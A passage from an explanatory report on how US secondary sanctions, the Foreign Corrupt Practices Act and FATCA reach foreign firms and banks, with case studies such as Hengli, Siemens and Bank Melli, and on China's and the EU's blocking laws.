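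The sanctions thus changed who bought the oil and probably lowered what Iran earned from each barrel, but they did not stop the trade. More recent falls in the trade are weak evidence of what sanctions can do, because the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026 and the US Navy began to blockade Iranian ports that April. After a pause, Washington reimposed the blockade on 13 July. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Iranian oil offers to Chinese buyers fall as US blockade bites*, reported fewer offers and higher prices in China that August. Brooks (2026), in *The US Blockade of Iran Holds*, argues that the blockade has stopped the trade, because China's total crude imports are about two million barrels a day below their pre-war level, roughly what Iran used to export. This is weak evidence about Iranian oil, since the war also cut shipments from other Gulf producers. But if Brooks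 is even partly right, the blockade has within months curbed a trade that continued through years of secondary sanctions.

### Russia after December 2023

Western countries imposed broad sanctions on Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and Russia replaced much of the lost trade with imports through China, Turkey and the Gulf. Executive Order 14114 targeted the banks handling payments for those imports. In June 2024 the Treasury widened its definition of Russia's military-industrial base to include nearly everyone it had blacklisted under its main Russia order, including Sberbank and VTB, the two largest Russian banks. From then on, a foreign bank could lose its American accounts over a payment for civilian goods if the payment involved a large Russian bank.

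The first effects came quickly. Turkish exports to Russia were about a third lower in the first quarter of 2024 than a year earlier. Chinese exports to Russia fell by about 16% in the year to March 2024, after growing strongly in 2023. Russian importers complained that large Chinese banks returned their yuan payments or held them for weeks, and banks in the United Arab Emirates closed Russian accounts. The US had hardly used its new power by then. It later punished a few banks under the order, including Keremet Bank in Kyrgyzstan in January 2025.

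Importers then rerouted much of the trade through small banks near the Russian border and agents who charged several per cent to pay Chinese suppliers. Chinese exports to Russia ended 2024 about 4% above their 2023 level. Total exports are a crude measure, because they include cars and clothing as well as machine tools, and a year-on-year comparison cannot separate the order's effect from that of other changes, such as a weaker rouble. Still, the order seems to have acted more like a tax on Russian imports than a ban. The tax probably fell hardest on Turkey, whose banks depend heavily on Western finance.

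Such pressure can also increase the trade it is meant to reduce. In 2025 Britain and the EU sanctioned Shandong Yulong, a new $20 billion Chinese refinery, for dealing in Russian oil. Foreign partners reacted much as they do to American sanctions. Chen, Yap and Tan report in *How sanctions made a showpiece Chinese refinery's Western partners run* that the refinery's overseas customers, banks and service providers withdrew and that global oil companies cut their sales to it. Because the sanctions had scared off its other suppliers, Yulong then bought more Russian crude than before and became the largest single Chinese user of Russian oil that arrives by sea.

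### Europe's blocking regulation

The EU adopted a blocking law in 1996 in response to the Helms-Burton Act and an American law against investment in Iran and Libya. It extended the law to the restored Iran sanctions in August 2018. The regulation forbids European companies to comply with the American measures it lists, bars European courts from giving effect to foreign judgments based on those measures, and lets companies sue to recover losses the measures cause. A company that would suffer serious damage by not complying with the measures may ask the European Commission for permission to comply.

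The main judgment on the regulation came from a dispute between Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank, and Telekom Deutschland, which supplied telephone and internet services to the bank's Hamburg branch. The United States put the bank back on its blacklist in November 2018, and less than two weeks later Telekom cancelled the contracts without giving a reason. Telekom's parent company, Deutsche Telekom, earned about half its revenue in the United States. The bank sued, and the German court asked the European Court of Justice what the regulation required.

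The Court ruled in December 2021 that the ban on compliance applies even if no American authority has ordered the company to comply, and that a private party such as Bank Melli can rely on it in court. A company may still cancel a contract without giving reasons. But if the evidence suggests that it did so to comply with American sanctions, the company must prove that it had another motive. If it cannot, a court may annul the cancellation, unless this would impose disproportionate losses on the company. In weighing those losses, the court should also consider whether the company had asked the Commission for permission to comply.

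The ruling gave the regulation some force in court, since a company usually knows its own motives better than its customer does. It also gave companies with large American businesses, on which American pressure works best, an argument for dropping a customer. The more a company stands to lose in the United States, the more easily it can show that keeping the customer would be disproportionate.

Most European firms had already decided to leave Iran. Germany can fine a company up to €500,000 for obeying American sanctions in breach of the regulation, but European authorities have rarely punished anyone, whereas BNP Paribas had paid almost $9 billion for breaking American sanctions. A company can also say that it left Iran for commercial reasons. This is usually at least partly true, because a project that no bank will finance is a bad investment, and the regulation cannot make New York banks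 lend.

### How China's Decree 835 works

China has more leverage than most governments that pass blocking laws, because many foreign companies need its customers and factories. Its Commerce Ministry issued Blocking Rules in 2021 but did not use them for five years. According to Bloomberg Government's *China’s Rare Defiance of US Sanctions Sparks Showdown Over Banks* (2026), China publicly denounced American sanctions while quietly letting its companies obey them.

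On 13 April 2026 China published a broader law, State Council Decree No. 835. The 2021 rules apply when a foreign state interferes with trade between China and a third country, as secondary sanctions do. Decree 835 covers any foreign measure that China regards as improper extraterritorial jurisdiction, including investigations and demands for data.

The process starts with a legal department of the State Council, China's cabinet, which decides whether a foreign measure is improper. According to Reed Smith, a law firm, the department must consider whether the measure violates international law, whether the regulated conduct has an "appropriate nexus" with the foreign state, and whether the measure harms China or its citizens and companies. It may also consider anything else it finds relevant. The nexus test resembles the "genuine connection" that customary law requires, but here a Chinese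 government department applies it to foreign governments' claims and has wide discretion.

If the department publishes its finding, nobody may carry out the foreign measure or help carry it out. CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026), a commentary by two Chinese lawyers, stresses how much flexibility the decree still leaves. A company may apply for consent to comply with the foreign measure. If it complies without consent, Chinese companies that suffer a loss can sue it, but the government cannot yet punish it. Officials may first call the company in for an interview and tell it to change its conduct. They may then issue a prohibition order to that company. Penalties follow only if it disobeys the order, and include fines, exclusion from public contracts, and limits on trade, data transfers and travel.

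The decree also creates a Malicious Entity List for foreigners who promote or take part in an improper measure. China can refuse them visas, freeze their property, and forbid people in China to trade with them. It can extend these penalties to organisations that they control or helped to set up. Lawyers disagree about whom the list will cover. The CTILS commentary predicts that it will cover mainly politicians, think tanks and advisers, and seldom businesses. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) warns that "promote" could include lobbying, or urging other companies to drop Chinese suppliers. The text permits either reading, so companies will learn more from the first few listings than from the wording.

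Private lawsuits may matter more to banks than the list. Chinese companies could already sue under earlier laws, and one case in a Nanjing court settled for 99.7 million yuan, about $14 million. Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026) describes two lawsuits over a larger sum. In July 2023 Haiyue, a state-controlled energy company, sent about $40 million to an oil trader in Hong Kong through two American banks, which never completed the transfers. Seven months later OFAC blacklisted the trader as an alleged front for Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and the banks then told Haiyue that the money was frozen or with OFAC. In early 2026 Haiyue sued the banks' Chinese subsidiaries in Beijing and Shanghai for the full amount plus interest.

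The American banks had little choice but to obey OFAC, because primary sanctions bind them directly. They also have assets in China that a Chinese court can reach. If Haiyue wins, obeying OFAC will cost them the amount they should have paid out, and other international banks will have to account for that cost.

### The order of 2 May 2026

In April 2026 the United States blacklisted Hengli Petrochemical, which runs a refinery in Dalian that can process 400,000 barrels a day. It accused Hengli of buying Iranian oil, which the company denies. Earlier American targets had mostly been smaller plants. On 2 May China's Commerce Ministry told everyone in the country to ignore the American sanctions on Hengli and four other refiners.

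The ministry issued the order under its 2021 Blocking Rules, even though Decree 835 had come out less than three weeks earlier, because the decree sends cases about trade with third countries to those rules first. The decree's first use came on 15 May, against an EU investigation into subsidies for Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) notes that the 2 May order covers the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies as well as foreigners in China. They can apply for an exemption, but if they violate the order without one, they risk warnings, fines of an unspecified size and lawsuits.

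Another part of the Chinese government had already been more cautious. Reuters' *China asks banks to pause new loans to US sanctioned refiners* relays a Bloomberg report, which Reuters could not verify, that the financial regulator told China's largest banks before 1 May to stop making new yuan loans to the five refiners, though not to call in old ones. Yuan loans do not pass through New York, so the regulator probably feared secondary sanctions on the banks themselves. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in April that Washington had warned two Chinese banks about Iranian business. If the report is right, China wanted its companies to defy the sanctions but did not want its largest banks to risk being sanctioned.

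Howe and Chen (2026) reported on 22 May that Hengli could carry on largely as usual, because it sold mostly within China, bought oil in yuan and had Beijing's support. But its foreign business suffered, and Wanhua Chemical, another Chinese company, suspended a long-term agreement to buy benzene from it.

Hengli also tried to save its Singapore trading arm, which employed about 100 people. *Hengli Petrochemical's Former Singapore Unit to Cease Operations, Sources Say* reports that the group cut the blacklisted refinery's stake in the unit from 100% to 5% and gave the rest to a local Chinese government entity. OFAC automatically extends a blacklisting only to companies that listed parties own at least half of, so the new structure should have helped, but the unit still prepared to close.

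The refinery next tried to get off Washington's blacklist. It bought at least two million barrels of West African crude and looked for more oil from suppliers that were not under sanctions, according to Channel Africa's *China’s Hengli seeks West African, Middle Eastern oil after sanctions*. It bought through a chain of trading firms to protect its partners. The effort failed within weeks. Adeyiga's *China’s Hengli Scraps Oil Deals, Cuts Output* reports that Hengli cancelled purchases of at least six million barrels and shut a major distillation unit. The refinery had run at 80% of capacity in May and 70% in early June, and was now at 50%.

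Traders said that Hengli could not find enough oil from unsanctioned suppliers. The war had made all Gulf oil scarce, so sanctions may not account for the whole decline. But the decline came two months after the Commerce Ministry's order and while Washington had temporarily lifted its sanctions on Iranian oil itself, which should have made oil easier to get. Hengli needed sellers in West Africa and traders in Singapore, and the order did not bind them.

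China's size seems to have protected its banks better than its blocking rules protected the refiners. In August 2026 Bessent announced Operation Economic Outcast and told every country to cut its financial ties with Iran. The United States had still not sanctioned any major Chinese bank, although China received more than 80% of Iran's oil shipments (Tang and Amiri, *The U.S. declared an ‘onslaught’ on Iran. China’s banks got a pass*, 2026). Washington and Beijing were trying to preserve a trade truce. When a reporter asked Bessent why he was not imposing secondary sanctions on Iran's trading partners, he replied, "Why would I want to blow up the global financial system?" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Trump's 'economic D-Day' threats become warnings for countries to sever financial ties*, 2026).

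The United States has continued to pursue smaller targets. On 23 November it blacklisted more than two dozen Iranian exchange houses, front companies and key personnel, and repeated that anyone who helped Iran evade sanctions could lose access to American finance, according to Xinhua's *U.S. imposes sanctions on shadow banking networks linked to Iran* (2026). The threat is most credible against a bank whose failure would not hurt the American financial system, because cutting off one of the world's largest banks would seriously damage the United States too.

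### Are secondary sanctions legal?

The American argument for secondary sanctions is that states are free to close their markets, which includes refusing a foreign bank an account in New York. On this view, a secondary sanction does not command the bank to do anything. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice declined to treat an American trade embargo as unlawful intervention in another country's affairs, which suggests that customary law leaves states considerable freedom to use economic pressure.

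China and the EU reply that this ignores the measure's purpose. The United States uses its control over New York accounts to decide whether a Chinese refiner may buy from Iran, even though China and Iran both permit the trade. China's Commerce Ministry said the sanctions on the five refiners violated international law because they restricted normal trade with third countries, and China objects in principle to sanctions the United Nations has not approved. Some secondary sanctions may also break trade agreements in which the United States has promised access to its market, though those agreements usually have exceptions for national security.

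The American argument is convincing for account restrictions, which do little more than withdraw a service. It is weaker for a full freeze, which deprives a foreigner of property over conduct that the United States may have had no authority to forbid. The governments that object also weaken their own case by starting to copy the method, as happened with antitrust in the 1980s. The EU has blacklisted Chinese companies over their dealings with Russia, while maintaining that its sanctions are not extraterritorial. Under Decree 835, China claims jurisdiction over conduct abroad that has an appropriate connection with China.

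### Is the dollar losing ground?

Critics of American sanctions have long warned that overuse will drive other countries to build payment systems that Washington cannot reach. Such systems now exist. China's CIPS network, which clears cross-border yuan payments, handled about 175 trillion yuan in 2024, over 40% more than in 2023. Russia and China settle most of their trade in roubles and yuan. Fortune (2026) notes that yuan payments are also harder for American authorities to see.

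So far the dollar has kept its central position despite losing these customers. It was on one side of 89% of the world's currency trades in April 2025, up slightly from three years earlier. Its share of central banks' reserves fell from about 71% in 1999 to about 57% in 2025, but that decline began long before the sanctions on Russia, and much of the lost share went to smaller Western currencies rather than the yuan. China limits the movement of money across its borders, which makes the yuan less useful to anyone who does not want to spend it in China.

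A sanctioned country and its main trading partner can manage without dollars, but most companies still cannot. A firm that switches currencies escapes only the jurisdiction that dollar clearing gives the United States. Hengli could pay in yuan throughout the summer of 2026 but still ran short of oil, because the sellers it needed had to consider their own banks, customers and insurers.

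## How does the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act reach foreign companies?

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 (FCPA) has power over foreign companies mostly because they raise money from American investors. It forbids bribing foreign officials to win business. It also requires companies with securities on American markets to keep accurate books and maintain internal controls, which are procedures for checking where their money goes. The Justice Department brings criminal cases, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, brings civil cases against listed companies.

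The accounting rules matter because bribery is hard to prove. A payment to a fictitious consultant is plainly a false entry in the books, and the SEC need not show intent. *Policeman for the World* (Christensen, Maffett and Rauter, 2020) examined 337 bribery-related FCPA actions against companies between 1977 and 2017. Among the actions with identifiable charges, nearly 75% included accounting violations and 63% included bribery.

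### Three groups of defendants

The bribery ban covers "issuers", "domestic concerns" and anyone else who acts on US territory, according to Jenner & Block's *Who is subject to the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA)?*

Issuers are companies that have securities registered in the United States or file reports with the SEC. They account for 75% of the actions in Christensen and colleagues' data. A company that moves from California to Singapore is still an issuer as long as its shares trade in New York. To stop being one, it must delist and end its duty to report to the SEC. A foreign company can usually end that duty once American trading is no more than 5% of its worldwide volume over a year. A firm with mostly American shareholders would first have to build up trading on another exchange, and would lose easy access to the world's largest pool of investors. Some companies avoid becoming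 issuers by never listing in the United States. The New York City Bar Association found that foreign companies not covered by the Act had substantial reservations about an American listing because it would subject them to the Act.

Delisting also doesn't remove a company's liability for violations it committed while listed. Baker Botts' *Takeaways from the Pause on Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Enforcement* gives the time limits for prosecution as five years for bribery and six for criminal accounting violations, and prosecutors can pause these limits for up to three years while they seek evidence abroad. The French engineering company Alstom left the New York Stock Exchange in 2004. Ten years later it pleaded guilty to accounting violations from when it was listed and agreed to pay $772 million.

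Domestic concerns are US citizens, nationals and residents, and businesses that are organised under US law or have their principal place of business in the country. As with nationality jurisdiction in general, a company leaves this group by moving both its place of incorporation and its principal place of business abroad. Its American employees and any American subsidiary it leaves behind are still domestic concerns. Since 1998 the Act has covered bribery by US citizens even when it takes place entirely abroad.

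Everyone else is liable only for acts on US territory, such as a meeting in Miami to plan a bribe. Moving abroad therefore protects a firm fairly well, if its agents also stay out of the United States. Prosecutors have argued that causing something to happen in the United States from abroad is enough, for example by sending money through an American bank. In 2011, a federal judge in Washington rejected a similar argument and dismissed a charge against a British defendant who had mailed a contract from Britain to the United States.

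### Siemens

Siemens, the German engineering company, listed its shares in New York in March 2001, according to Foley & Lardner's *Siemens Settles Largest Ever FCPA Enforcement Action* (2008). The listing made it an issuer under the Act, which was enough for American prosecutors to charge the parent company. Over the next six years, Siemens spent about $805.5 million on bribes to foreign officials. Computerwoche's *Siemens pleads guilty to bribery related charges* describes some of them. Four subsidiaries paid more than $1.7 million in kickbacks to the Iraqi government for 42 contracts worth over $80 million, and Siemens Argentina paid officials for favourable treatment in a $1 billion identity card project.

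The case began in Germany, where Munich police searched Siemens offices in November 2006. The company then hired American lawyers to investigate and gave their findings to German and US authorities. In December 2008 the parent pleaded guilty in Washington to violating the accounting rules, and three subsidiaries pleaded guilty to conspiracy. Siemens did not admit bribery. Authorities said the plea let it remain eligible for many US government contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Siemens to pay fines in criminal probe*.

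Siemens and its subsidiaries paid $450 million in criminal fines, and the parent gave up $350 million in profits to the SEC. The previous FCPA record was $44 million. The criminal fines were a third of the minimum that federal sentencing guidelines suggested, because Siemens had co-operated. Siemens also paid German prosecutors €201 million in 2007 and €395 million in 2008, according to Ropes & Gray's *Siemens Agrees to Pay the Largest FCPA Penalty Ever Imposed* (2008).

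Siemens left the New York exchange in 2014. If it had left in 2006, when police raided its offices, it would still have been liable for more than five years of conduct as a listed company and wanted to keep its American contracts. The listing gave American prosecutors jurisdiction, but much of their evidence came from the authorities in Munich and from Siemens itself.

### The limit in Hoskins

Individual foreigners are harder to charge than listed companies. Lawrence Hoskins, a British citizen, worked in Paris for Alstom. American prosecutors accused him of helping to hire consultants who bribed Indonesian officials, so that Alstom's subsidiary in Connecticut could win a contract for a power station. He had not come to the United States while he worked on the deal, so prosecutors charged him with conspiracy. Under ordinary American law, people can be guilty of conspiring to commit an offence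 they could not have committed alone.

In 2018 the federal appeals court in New York refused to apply that principle. The Act lists the people it covers, and the court held that foreigners outside the list who act abroad cannot be guilty as conspirators or accomplices. Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOJ and SEC Publish Second Edition of "A Resource Guide"* notes that the Act does cover officers, employees and agents of American companies. Prosecutors therefore tried to prove that Hoskins was an agent of the Connecticut subsidiary. A jury agreed in 2019, but the trial judge set aside its verdict on the FCPA charges because the subsidiary had not controlled him. The appeals court upheld her decision in 2022. Hoskins still received a fifteen-month sentence for money laundering.

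The ruling binds federal courts only in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, and a federal judge in Chicago has declined to follow it. Where it applies, it protects foreign managers of a relocated firm who do not work for an issuer or an American company. It does not protect the firm itself if the firm is listed in New York.

### A broader British law

Section 7 of the UK Bribery Act 2010 covers any company that does part of its business in Britain. Such a company is liable if someone acting for it pays a bribe anywhere in the world to win it business. The bribe needs no link to Britain, and prosecutors need not show that any manager knew about it. The company has a defence if it can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery.

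British government guidance says that a London listing alone does not amount to carrying on business in the UK. A foreign company can leave the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act's issuer group by giving up American investors, and may still sell to American customers. To escape section 7 of the UK Bribery Act, it would have to give up its British business, so section 7 ties liability much more closely to market access.

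The Serious Fraud Office, which enforces the British Act, used section 7 against Airbus, a company registered in the Netherlands and run from France. In 2020 Airbus agreed to pay the office about €991 million over bribery in five countries outside Britain. But such cases are rare and slow. In May 2026 Ultra Electronics, a British defence company, agreed to pay £10 million in fines and £4.8 million in costs over contracts in Oman and Algeria, according to Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Summer Review 2026* (2026). The investigation had taken about eight years.

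### Why companies settle

American companies have feared indictment since 2002, when the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after prosecutors charged it with obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned Andersen's conviction three years later, too late to save the firm. An indicted company may lose government contracts, lenders and customers before any trial.

Prosecutors can instead offer a deferred prosecution agreement, in which they file charges but suspend them, usually for about three years. The company accepts the facts, pays a penalty and improves its controls. Sometimes it must also pay a monitor, an outside expert who reports on its progress to the government. If the company keeps its promises, prosecutors drop the charges. The Justice Department first used such an agreement in an FCPA case in January 2005, with the agricultural company Monsanto. Christensen and colleagues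 cite a finding that the department has since resolved 75% of its corporate FCPA cases through these agreements or similar ones in which it files no charges.

Companies also report themselves, which was the most common way FCPA cases came to light. Since March 2026 the Justice Department has normally declined to prosecute a company that reports voluntarily, co-operates fully and fixes the problem, unless the misconduct was especially serious. The company must still give up its profits from the misconduct. One that narrowly misses these conditions can have its fine cut by 50% to 75%. The first company to avoid prosecution under this policy was Balt, a French maker of medical devices with an American subsidiary. It had bribed a senior doctor at a French public hospital to get the hospital to buy its products, and it resolved the case by giving up $1.2 million and settling with the French authorities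 (Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026)).

Settling can still be expensive. Walmart paid $282 million in penalties in 2019, and also spent $613 million investigating itself and $294 million on its compliance programme, but it avoided a long trial that could have cost far more. Because companies tend to settle, judges seldom rule on how far the Act extends, as with OFAC's dollar cases. One of the few companies now fighting a case is the parent of the voting-machine maker Smartmatic, which prosecutors indicted in 2025 over alleged bribes in the Philippines. The company says that no other company had faced an FCPA indictment for 15 years. It also says that the government is punishing it for its role in the 2020 US election, which the government denies.

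### The complaint that only Americans were bound

For its first two decades, the Act mainly restrained American companies. Other Western governments tolerated foreign bribery, and American companies complained that they were losing contracts to foreign rivals who were free to pay bribes. Brewster (2017) finds in *Enforcing the FCPA* that presidents responded by deliberately under-enforcing the law while they and Congress pressed for an international agreement.

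The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, signed in December 1997, requires its members to make foreign bribery a crime, whoever commits it, and to help with one another's investigations. It came into force in February 1999 and now has 46 parties, not including China or India. To comply with the Convention, the United States extended the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act in 1998 to foreigners who act on US territory.

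The Convention required companies' home countries to pass laws, and it also made foreign companies easier to prosecute. The United States brought four FCPA actions against non-US companies before 2005 and 97 from 2005 to 2017. All but two involved companies based in Convention countries. Foreign authorities helped in just over half of the actions, most often those of the company's home country, where it kept its records. Other changes also contributed to the increase, including deferred prosecution and stricter American rules on internal controls. But the pattern suggests that a firm could weaken American enforcement against it by moving to a country that does not co-operate, even if it kept its New York listing.

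### What enforcement changed

Christensen and colleagues used the rise in cases around 2005 to estimate how enforcement affected companies. They first compared direct investment between pairs of countries from 2002 to 2012. If American enforcement deterred companies, Convention countries' investment in highly corrupt countries should have fallen after 2004, relative to their investment in less corrupt countries and to investment from countries outside the Convention. They then compared companies that had an American listing or business with companies beyond US jurisdiction.

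| Outcome in highly corrupt countries | Change after 2004, relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|
| Direct investment from Convention countries other than the US | 2.9% lower |
| Capital spending by non-US firms under US jurisdiction | About 16% lower |
| Time those firms took to complete a takeover | 34% longer, or about 43 days |
| Share of SEC-registered firms active there that reported weak internal controls | 7.5 percentage points lower |

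American investment did not fall more than investment from other Convention countries, which suggests that wider enforcement did not put American companies at a disadvantage to companies from those countries. Investment from countries that had never actively enforced their own bribery laws also fell by 3.0%. This is good evidence that the threat of American enforcement mattered, since companies there had little to fear at home.

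On average, countries outside the Convention did not replace the investment that Convention countries withdrew from corrupt countries. But those that already had investments in a corrupt country increased them, by about a third as much as Convention countries withdrew. A relocated firm may therefore lose business to competitors from these countries that the Act does not cover.

The estimates depend on treating 2005 as the turning point for every country. They show no significant effect on investment when the change is instead dated from the first American case against a company from each home country. The comparison between firms under and outside US jurisdiction is more convincing, because it looks at spending in the same country and year. It could still exaggerate the fall in investment if companies outside US jurisdiction took over some of the projects.

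These figures also measure investment, not bribery. Companies may have avoided corrupt countries because compliance was expensive, even if they did not intend to pay bribes. Another study, which the paper cites, used share prices to conclude that bribery had probably been profitable even for companies that were caught. The Act seems to have made companies more careful about where they invest and how they keep their books, but there is less evidence that it reduced corruption.

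### The pause and after

On 10 February 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to stop opening new FCPA cases for 180 days, with exceptions allowed, and to review its existing ones. He told reporters that the Act had made it "very very hard from a practical standpoint to make deals", according to the International Bar Association's *Trump’s ‘America First’ stamp on foreign bribery enforcement*.

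The pause ended on 9 June, when the department published new guidelines. In them, it told prosecutors to concentrate on bribery that involves cartels, harms identifiable American companies or threatens national security, and on cases with clear evidence of individual corrupt intent. By then the review had ended about half of the open investigations, according to Just Security's *A Year Later* (2026). The department also released several companies early from their settlements, including the Swiss engineering group ABB.

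The Justice Department brought seven FCPA actions in 2025, two of them against companies, and the SEC brought none. WilmerHale's *FCPA Year-in-Review* (2026) calls this the lowest level since the firm began counting in 2010. FCPA penalties were nearly $6 billion in 2020, during Trump's first term. The SEC's specialist unit has in effect closed, and the SEC had brought no new FCPA case by mid-July 2026.

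Some lawyers expected the new priorities to shift enforcement towards foreign companies, since "America First" gave prosecutors a reason to pursue competitors of American firms. Cases so far include both a French company, Balt, and a Nebraska one, Scoular, which agreed in July 2026 to pay $10 million over bribes to Mexican border officials.

The department abandoned its most prominent foreign case. In 2024 prosecutors charged the Indian billionaire Gautam Adani and others over an alleged plan to pay about $250 million in bribes for solar energy contracts in India and hide the bribes from American investors. In May 2026 the department asked a judge to dismiss the charges, arguing that the conduct was foreign, had not affected American companies and was better left to India. In August the judge dismissed the case against Adani but kept charges against some other defendants and criticised the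 department's conduct, according to CBS News' *Judge grants DOJ's request to dismiss charges against billionaire Adani*.

Prosecutors have continued to pursue individuals. In October 2026 Jald Jensen, a former sales manager at an aircraft maintenance company, pleaded guilty to charges announced in 2013. Panama had arrested him in May 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026). In November the Justice Department announced its first case under the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act, a companion law against foreign officials who demand bribes (WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026)).

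Enforcement fell because of an executive order, new priorities and the loss of experienced prosecutors. Congress did not narrow the FCPA during this period, and foreign companies still needed American investors. Leverage of this kind therefore depends on governments' continued willingness to use it, and a company deciding whether to relocate has to consider both the law and how later governments might enforce it. Other countries can replace only part of the American effort. Britain, France and Switzerland have formed a joint anti-corruption task force, but they cannot bring charges based on a New York listing.

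The time limits on prosecution preserve some deterrence. Compliance officers told Just Security that a later administration could still prosecute bribes paid under this one. With a five-year limit, however, much of the conduct from 2025 will be too old to charge by 2030 unless prosecutors can suspend the limit. In March 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced a bill to extend it to ten years.

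## How did FATCA make foreign banks report to the United States?

An American founder who moves with her software company from California to Singapore still owes US income tax, because the United States taxes its citizens on their worldwide income. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, used to have trouble finding out what people like her earned. A bank in Singapore had no reason to tell the IRS about her account, and some foreign banks sold secrecy to Americans. In 2009 the Swiss bank UBS admitted helping clients hide accounts from the IRS and paid $780 million to settle criminal charges.

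Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) in March 2010. The Act makes foreign intermediaries, including banks with no office in the United States, report on their customers. It is aimed at people and their assets, not companies that relocate, but other laws could use the same method.

### The 30% charge

FATCA applies to foreign banks, brokers, investment funds and some insurers. Each must search its records for US citizens and residents, and for foreign companies with substantial American owners, and report on them every year. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, *Withholdable payments to foreign financial institutions*, a report contains the customer's name, address and taxpayer number, the account number and balance, and usually the sums paid in and out. Reporting generally starts at a balance of $50,000. Wealthier customers must also declare their foreign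 assets to the IRS, so it can compare their declarations with the institutions' reports.

A foreign institution that refuses to take part loses 30% of certain payments from the United States, such as interest and dividends. The U.S. Code requires the "withholding agent", meaning whoever makes the payment, to deduct this money. Participating institutions register with the IRS and receive a number to show to American payers. According to the IRS's *FATCA information for U.S. financial institutions and entities*, a payer must withhold the 30% if it cannot document that a foreign institution complies. The US government therefore never has to collect the money abroad, because American companies deduct it before it leaves the country. It also doesn't have to prove wrongdoing, whereas OFAC must do so before it can fine a foreign company.

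Congress also wanted to reach institutions with no American income of their own. The Act requires participating banks to withhold 30% from some payments they pass on to customers and institutions that refuse to co-operate. The Treasury has repeatedly postponed this rule for payments between foreign institutions, perhaps because the basic charge was enough.

### What refusal would cost a bank

Suppose a bank in Lisbon receives $100 million a year in interest and dividends from the United States. If it refuses to report, American payers withhold $30 million of that. The withholding applies to the whole payment, so it can exceed the bank's profit. If the bank spends $80 million a year to fund these investments, it makes $20 million before the withholding and loses $10 million after it, unless a tax treaty lets it reclaim some of the money.

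If reporting cost $25 million to set up and $5 million a year to run, the bank would spend $50 million on it over five years. Refusing would cost the bank $150 million over the same period. Refusal would be cheaper only if the bank's American income were below about $33 million a year.

*Cross-Border Tax Evasion After the Common Reporting Standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2018) cites cost estimates for a similar international scheme that range from about $100 million for computer systems to $800 million in start-up costs for an affected institution. The Lisbon bank would do better to refuse if complying cost $800 million, but a bank with operations complicated enough to face that cost would probably earn far more than $100 million from the United States. Many banks also feared losing wider access to dollars.

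Nearly all foreign banks complied. About 123,000 foreign institutions filed reports for 2022, according to *The IRS Has Not Successfully Addressed the Highest Balance Foreign Account Tax* (2026), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration. Between 2014 and 2022, American payers withheld over $4 billion from institutions that did not take part. At the 30% withholding rate, this implies about $13 billion in payments, a very small part of what the United States paid foreign investors over those nine years.

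### How governments removed the privacy obstacle

In many countries, the reports that FATCA required were illegal. A Belgian bank risked breaking Belgian privacy law if it sent a customer's balance straight to Washington, and would lose 30% of its American income if it didn't. European governments chose to negotiate, though they could have forbidden their banks to comply, as they later did over Iran. By July 2014, when withholding began, more than 80 countries had agreed to co-operate, and even Russia and China were starting to, as Mother Jones (2014) reported.

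Under most of these intergovernmental agreements, a bank reports to its own country's tax authority, which passes the information to the IRS (Accounting Today's *IRS spent $380M on FATCA, but still can’t enforce it*). The partner country changes its law to require its banks to report, and in return the United States exempts them from the 30% charge unless they seriously fail to comply. The threat to the banks was enough to make governments change their laws, and those governments' officials then did much of the enforcement.

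The other governments also disliked tax evasion, which helped. They had opposed the purpose of the American sanctions on Iran, but with FATCA they mostly objected to the method, and soon wanted to use it themselves.

### The Common Reporting Standard

Once foreign banks were identifying which of their customers were American, other governments asked for the same information about their own residents. In 2013 the G20 group of large economies asked the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, to design a common system. The OECD published the Common Reporting Standard in July 2014. The first countries began collecting data in 2016 and exchanging it in 2017.

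| | FATCA | Common Reporting Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Customers to report | US citizens and residents | Residents of other participating countries |
| Main recipient of the data | The United States | Every participating country that also supplies data |
| Penalty for a bank that refuses | 30% of certain US payments | Whatever its own country's law provides |
| Coverage | Agreements with 113 countries in 2022 | 116 jurisdictions exchanging data by late 2025 |

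The Standard gives small countries information they could not have obtained alone. Denmark could hardly have made banks in Hong Kong report by threatening to tax their Danish dividends. It gets their reports because Hong Kong has joined a system in which members exchange data. But compliance depends on each member's willingness to police its own banks. OECD's *International community meets in New Delhi to reflect on latest advances* (2025) reports that of 108 jurisdictions reviewed for how well the system works in practice, 68 were on track, 19 partly compliant and 21 non-compliant.

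According to the same announcement, the exchanges in 2024 covered 171 million accounts with almost €13 trillion in assets, and governments have identified at least €135 billion in additional revenue. That revenue includes the proceeds of voluntary disclosure programmes and ordinary investigations, some of which would have happened anyway.

The United States has not joined the Standard. It already gets the information it wants through FATCA, and joining would require American banks to report far more about their foreign customers.

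### Did people hide less money?

Researchers cannot count hidden accounts directly, so they look for traces such as the investment created by "round-tripping", in which an American sends money to a secret account in, say, the Cayman Islands and uses it to buy US shares. Official statistics record the purchase as Cayman investment in the United States. In *Transparency and Tax Evasion*, De Simone, Lester and Markle (2020) compared investment in the United States from tax havens with investment from other countries, before and after FATCA. They assumed that FATCA, which targets only Americans, gave genuine foreign investors no reason to change their behaviour.

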